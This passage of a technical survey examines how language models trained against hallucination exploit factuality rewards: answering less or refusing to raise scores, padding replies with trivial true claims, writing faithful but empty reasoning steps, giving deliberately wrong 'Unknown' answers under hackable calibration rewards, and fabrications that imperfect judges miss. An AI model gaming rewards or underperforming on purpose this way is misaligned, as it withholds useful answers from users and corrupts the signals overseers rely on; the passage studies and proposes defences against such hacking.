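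In November 2026 the firm put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. On the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply the following results:

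| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini ranks higher because it makes less than a third as many errors.

The firm's overall ranking of models now also discourages weak guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, answers 20% wrongly and abstains on the other 20%, one more guess raises the combined score only if it has more than about a 77% chance of being right.

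Rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra, at 59%.

Different penalties for wrong answers could explain the spread from 4% to 59%, but so could different training examples or different instructions about when to answer. The developers have not disclosed enough about how they trained these models to attribute the spread to their training objectives. Reasoning effort also differs, as the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for maximum effort and the Google figures are for high effort.

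## How models exploit whole-response factuality scores, 2025 and 2026

Rewarding correct answers and abstention works well for questions with one short answer, which is right, wrong or missing. But a biography or a piece of medical advice can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Developers usually split such a reply into separate claims, have a judge check each one, and combine the verdicts into a single score. The judge is typically another language model, sometimes with a search tool. Training can raise this score without making the reply more useful, and how it does so depends on how the verdicts are combined.

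### Saying less

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long reply a score of 1 if the judge found support for every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. The more claims a reply makes, the less likely it is to pass. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, a reply with 5 claims is entirely true 77% of the time, and one with 16 claims only 44% of the time. The researchers expected this and subtracted up to 0.2 from replies with little detail. In this example, the short reply still has a higher expected reward than the long one even after the full deduction, at 0.57 compared with 0.44.

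They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, and tested them on three sets of questions. FACTS Grounding supplies a document with each question, while LongFact and FactScore test what the model knows. Multiplying the published number of claims per reply by their accuracy gives these averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | True claims, before training | True claims, after | False claims, before | False claims, after |
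|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| FactScore | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

On the first two tests, training removed about three true claims from the replies for every false one. On FactScore, where most of the model's claims had been false, training removed ten false claims per reply and slightly increased the number of true ones. MiMo-7B lost true claims on all three tests.

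Some of the improvement on FactScore came from refusals. The trained Qwen models declined about 30% of its questions, and the scoring counted a refusal as fully correct because it contains no false claim. The share of fully correct replies rose from 5% to 44%, so roughly two thirds of those replies may have been refusals. The models learned this caution quickly. MiMo's rate of wrong answers to trivia questions fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, before most of its gain in accuracy. The caution could also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model recognised no unanswerable questions.

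Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep replies informative. One rewarded a reply if the judge rated it more informative than the original model's reply, regardless of accuracy. This hardly changed the number of claims, possibly because the judge still marked down the original replies for their errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original reply. It made replies longer late in training but produced the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

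### Padding with true claims

If the score is the share of claims that are false, a model can also improve it by writing more. A reply with 10 claims, 2 of them false, has an error rate of 20%. Adding 30 trivial true claims lowers the rate to 5% without removing either error. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this dilution in *Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical language model. They list it, along with excessive caution, as a way to exploit a penalty on the error rate, but they do not measure how often it happens.

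Their remedy groups claims with similar meanings, keeps one claim $k$ from each group, and gives it a weight $w_k$:

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\, e_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the checker refutes the claim or cannot find enough evidence for it, and 0 if it finds support. If the 30 extra claims only restate three facts, grouping leaves 13 claims, and with equal weights the error rate is 15% instead of 5%.

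The formula protects better against repetition than against irrelevance. Thirty different trivial facts would all remain after the grouping. The weights are meant to make marginal claims count less, but each weight is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the reply, so a trivial claim with a sentence to itself can have a weight close to 1.

To prevent excessive caution, Dou and colleagues apply the penalty only to replies that are already good. Each reply gets a task score from 0 to 1 based on a list of medical criteria. The penalty is almost zero below a task score of 0.75 and almost complete above 0.95. Between these values, the total reward can fall as the task score rises. With a weighted error rate of 20%, a reply with a task score of 0.80 gets a total reward of 0.785, while one with a task score of 0.95 gets 0.751. A model that cannot remove its errors may therefore earn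 a higher reward by answering less fully.

### Faithful but empty steps

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some developers score each sentence of it. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions from a supplied document. When the final answer was correct, each sentence of the reasoning earned +1 if a checking model found it faithful to the document and −1 if not. The models began to write sentences that were correct but added nothing to the argument.

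The researchers responded by penalizing redundancy. For each faithful sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence's score drops by 0.2 for each time the reasoning has returned to the earlier one, so the first repetition scores 0.8 and the fifth scores 0. Another penalty discourages repeated sequences of words.

With both penalties, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave faithful answers 79.8% of the time. This fell to 77.9% without the redundancy penalty and to 74.1% without the penalty for repeated words, so repeated words did more damage than subtler redundancy. Neither penalty applies to a sentence that is true and new but irrelevant, such as an unrelated detail copied from the document.

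### Wrong answers on purpose

A reward for accurate confidence can favor a deliberately wrong answer, as the discussion of RLCR explained. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards have this flaw. A model states a confidence $c$ and receives $f(c)$ if its answer is correct and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. The paper calls a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions. First, $f(c)$ must rise with $c$ and $g(c)$ must fall. Second, the model must maximize its expected reward by stating its true probability of being correct. Third, the expected reward for an honest statement must rise with that probability, so that the model always gains by finding a better answer.

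A short calculation turns the last condition into a simple test. If the answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model states this honestly, the expected reward is

$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$$

Reporting confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward, so a very small change in the stated confidence has almost no effect on that reward. The derivative of $V$ is therefore $f(p) - g(p)$. $V$ rises only if a correct answer earns more than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. The theorem also shows that the gap between $f$ and $g$ never shrinks as confidence rises, so it is enough to check that $f$ is at least as large as $g$ when confidence is close to zero.

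If the Brier score in RLCR has a weight of $k$, a correct answer with confidence $c$ earns $f(c) = 1 - k(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $g(c) = -kc^2$. At zero confidence, these rewards are $1-k$ and 0, so the reward is safe only if $k$ is at most 1. With $k = 2$, a model that answers honestly and reports its true probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model would then do better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

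Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn this by training Qwen2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions with two of the source passages removed. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Hackable | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, $k=1$ | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, $k=2$ | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
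| Correctness and log loss | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With $k=2$, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where an honest attempt is least likely to be rewarded. Some replies late in training were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model was also giving up on questions it could have answered, so these replies may not be honest abstention.

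A hackable reward did not always lead to hacking. With $k=2$, accuracy dropped to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed on another mathematics set, BigMath, even on its hard problems, which the model solved only 32% of the time. One of the non-hackable rewards also reduced accuracy, from 53% to 33% on the easier DeepMath problems.

The theorem also connects confidence rewards with penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a model faces a test with a required probability $t$, where a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, and it answers only if its confidence $c$ is above $t$. Averaging over many such tests, with a weight $w(t)$ for each threshold, gives

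$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Apart from added constants, every reward that meets the weaker form of the three conditions can be written this way. The weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives the RLCR reward exactly. Stating a confidence of 0.7 under RLCR is therefore like answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every higher one.

### One score for many claims

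When a long reply gets a single score, the credit-assignment problem described earlier can also make true claims less probable. If a biography contains nine true claims and one invented date, the all-or-nothing reward gives it 0, and the update can lower the probability of all ten claims. These errors partly cancel over many samples, because the true claims also occur in replies that score 1. But this cancellation is slow, and it works poorly when almost no reply is entirely correct. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of supported claims, which still gives every sentence in a reply the same score. This was slightly better for the accuracy of individual claims but made little difference to the share of fully correct replies.

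The opposite mistake is to reward false reasoning because it leads to a correct answer. Nie and colleagues found that 67% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to questions about news articles were faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were faithful in every sentence. Training the model to answer correctly made its answers more faithful and its reasoning less faithful, because the training reinforced everything that came before a correct answer.

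To test whether this matters, the researchers took cases with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on the false steps, and the model being tested gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. That figure is high partly because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time.

Many of these mistakes involve facts the model can state correctly when asked directly. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,500 problems and had a larger model find the error in each failed solution by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They then asked the smaller model about the relevant fact separately. In about two thirds of the failures, it had misstated a fact in its reasoning but answered correctly when asked about that fact alone. Better credit assignment could correct such errors without teaching the model anything new.

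### Rewards for claims and steps

Several methods now give parts of a reply their own scores, but they all keep some role for the whole reply.

| Method | Unit | Effect of a bad unit | Role of the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Sentence of reasoning | Scores −1 | Sentence scores apply only if the answer is correct |
| Dou and colleagues | One exchange with a patient | Multiplies the reward by a factor between 0 and 1 | Sets the reward before this reduction |
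| Hu and colleagues | Step of reasoning | Changes the size of its update by at most 20% | Sets the direction of the update |

Dou and colleagues apply their method to simulated medical consultations. Suppose a consultation has a reward of 0.8, and its group has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary exchange has an advantage of +1. If one exchange repeats an earlier question, the method multiplies its reward by 0.1, and its advantage becomes (0.08 − 0.6)/0.2, or −2.6. The update discourages the repeated question and still encourages the rest of the consultation.

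In their comparison, training on the final result alone improved the medical content but led to more redundant questions. A repetition penalty on the whole consultation reduced the redundancy but made the conversation much less logical. Penalising only the repetitive exchanges reduced repetition and kept the conversation coherent.

Hu and colleagues' method checks reasoning steps without an outside source. The model compares each step with its other attempts at the same problem and checks whether they support or contradict it. Attempts that reached a correct answer count for more. The method then scales the reinforcement each step receives by its consistency, but the effect is deliberately small. In a successful reply, a step two standard deviations less consistent than average still gets 90% of the usual reinforcement. When the researchers removed the scaling and the limit on it, accuracy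 on MATH-500 was 76.0%, compared with 85.4% for the full method.

After this training, the share of problems in which the model misstated a known fact fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning may account for part of the drop, because the comparison is with the model before this training. Agreement between attempts is also an imperfect sign of truth, because a model can repeat the same misconception in every attempt.

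Nie and colleagues combine sentence scores with resampling. When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the program cuts the reasoning just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. The two attempts share a beginning, so any difference in reward must come from what follows. This comparison mattered more than either penalty. Without it, the share of faithful answers fell from 79.8% to 67.2%.

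### Whether smaller units make training short-sighted

Scoring each sentence does not bring back label bias or teacher forcing, because the judge can read the whole reply before scoring any part and the model still learns from text it wrote. But training can become short-sighted in another way if a sentence's reward doesn't include its effect on later sentences.

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the rewards that follow it. When the answer is correct, the method of Nie and colleagues instead gives the tokens of each reasoning sentence only that sentence's reward, minus an average. If a model writes "Next, the dates of his early life" and then invents three dates, the introduction keeps its full reward because it makes no false claim, even though it led to the fabrications. Resampling does not fix this, because the program cuts the text at the first invented date and keeps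 the introduction. The empty steps described above have a similar cause, since a sentence can earn its reward without helping to reach the answer.

Judges can also misread a step by taking it out of context. When Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the model's reasoning, results improved on questions that came with a document but fell on LongFact. They suggest that the judge counted tentative ideas as errors even though the model later corrected them. In the end, they had the model summarise its reasoning and checked only the summary.

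### Making one reward depend on another

Replies also have to be well written, but averaging a faithfulness score with a writing score lets good writing make up for fabrication. In *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a reply scores 1 for faithfulness if the judge finds no unsupported passage. Otherwise, its faithfulness score is minus the unsupported share of its text. Suppose one reply has a writing score of 1 but is 5% invented, and another is faithful but has a writing score of 0. Their averages are almost the same, at 0.475 and 0.5. HARPO adds the writing score only if the judge finds no unsupported passage, so the first reply gets −0.05 and the second gets 1.

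A model could still dilute the penalty by adding more text around an invented passage, but the incentive to do so is small because removing the passage raises the reward by at least 1.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The summarisation column shows how many of 831 summaries the judge flagged, and the last two columns are scores on a public test of chatbots.

| Training | Summaries flagged | Creative writing | Difficult general prompts |
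|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

Compared with averaging, HARPO reduced flagged summaries from 31 to 9 but made creative writing slightly worse. However, HARPO also changes the order of the training tasks, starting mostly with creative writing and moving towards faithfulness. With the same conditional reward, the judge flagged 4.1% of summaries when the order was random and 9.6% when it was reversed. The order therefore mattered a great deal, and the conditional reward alone does not explain the result. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

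### Response length and sequence-level ratios

The update rule can favour long or short replies even when the reward does not. In its usual form, GRPO divides each reply's contribution by its length $T$. Leaving aside the correction for older samples, a reply with advantage $A$ contributes

$$\frac{A}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose two wrong replies both have an advantage of −1. If one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the first and −0.001 in the second. Training therefore discourages each invented sentence less when it is part of a long reply. Among correct replies, short ones get more encouragement per token.

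Liu and colleagues described this bias in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which had made stated penalties ineffective in some of the abstention experiments. Tan and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for most of their models, while HARPO keeps the division by length. Without that division, every token in the example has a weight of −1, but the long reply has ten times as many terms in the update as the short one.

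The reward can easily outweigh this bias. In the HARPO experiments, training on faithfulness alone quickly made summaries shorter, and training on writing alone made them steadily longer, although both used the same update rule.

A separate question is how to correct for samples that came from a slightly older version of the model. GRPO calculates a ratio for each token, $r_t$, which is its new probability divided by its old one. It ignores further gains from tokens whose ratios have moved too far. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole reply:

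$$s(y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

For a four-token reply with ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, the product is 1.08 and $s$ is about 1.02. If the reply has a positive advantage and the limit for single tokens is 1.2, GRPO stops raising the probability of the first token but continues with the other three. GSPO uses the average change of about 2% for the whole reply and gives all four tokens the same weight.

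The sequence-level ratio $s$ applies to the whole response, as the reward does, and it reduces the influence of any one unusual token. It does not help identify a false claim. It also leaves the length effect in place, because differentiating $s$ puts a factor of $1/T$ in front of the sum over tokens. The choice of ratio is separate from the choice of credit assignment, and Dou and colleagues combine a GSPO-style update with different advantages for each exchange.

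### Fewer fabrications without an evident loss

A drop in fabrication is convincing evidence of progress only if replies remain as complete. Dou and colleagues checked completeness with HealthBench, which grades medical replies against lists of criteria, so leaving out important advice lowers the score. Adding their factuality reward to the training of a 235-billion-parameter model lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.7% to 2.5% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.6% to 2.1%. The HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty on the error rate reduced fabrication by about as much but severely damaged the model's medical reasoning. HealthBench may still not detect the loss of useful details that its criteria don't cover.

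The researchers also compared the model's claims with its internal knowledge. After training, 44.9% of its false claims agreed with what it internally represented as true, a larger share than before. They conclude that training mainly stopped the model from contradicting its internal knowledge rather than adding to it. This fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that many errors involve facts the model can state correctly in isolation.

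Completeness is easier to check when the judge has all the relevant information. Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaFu*, describe a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that answers questions about users' interests from a compressed record of their activity. During training, a judge compares each answer with the original text of the record. The reward is

$$R(y) = b(y) - \sum_{c=1}^{4} w_c\, e_c(y)$$

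where $b$ is a bonus for completeness and $e_c$ is 1 if the answer contains an error of type $c$. The four types are fabrication, missing information, wrong dates and faulty reasoning. Leaving something out can therefore cost the model twice, through a lower bonus and through the penalty for missing information. But each type of error counts only once. An answer that invents one purchase loses as much as an answer that invents five, so after the first invention the penalty gives no reason to avoid another.

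### Errors in the judge

All of these rewards depend on a judge that makes mistakes. In the table, precision is the share of items the judge flagged that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, used by Nie and colleagues | Human labels on 200 replies | Precision 86%, recall 83% |
| HARPO's judge | Human labels in the RAGTruth test set | Precision 86%, recall 72% |
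| GPT-4o on the same test set | The same human labels | Precision 56%, recall 93% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, judging its own steps | GPT-4.1 | 85% agreement |

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, caught almost all the faulty replies, but human annotators found 44% of the replies it flagged acceptable. Such false alarms can make a model say less, because a reply with more claims is more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of each other, an entirely true reply fails the all-or-nothing test 28% of the time with 16 claims and 10% of the time with 5.

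Training can leave or even encourage fabrications that the judge misses. Yu and colleagues warn that they used the same judge to train and test HARPO. That judge flagged only 9 of 831 summaries after training, but it had found just 61% of the faulty summaries in a human-labelled set. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used a different judge, with access to a search engine, for two of their three tests.

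Errors can also arise before the judge reaches a verdict. The small model that Dou and colleagues used to split replies into claims found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found. To save time, their system also reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings. They acknowledge that it could treat claims with slightly different drug doses as equivalent.

The choice of judge can determine whether training improves faithfulness. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave faithful answers 90.1% of the time before training. The same training method raised this to 91.5% with HHEM-2.1 as the judge but lowered it to 83.4% with Qwen3-8B.
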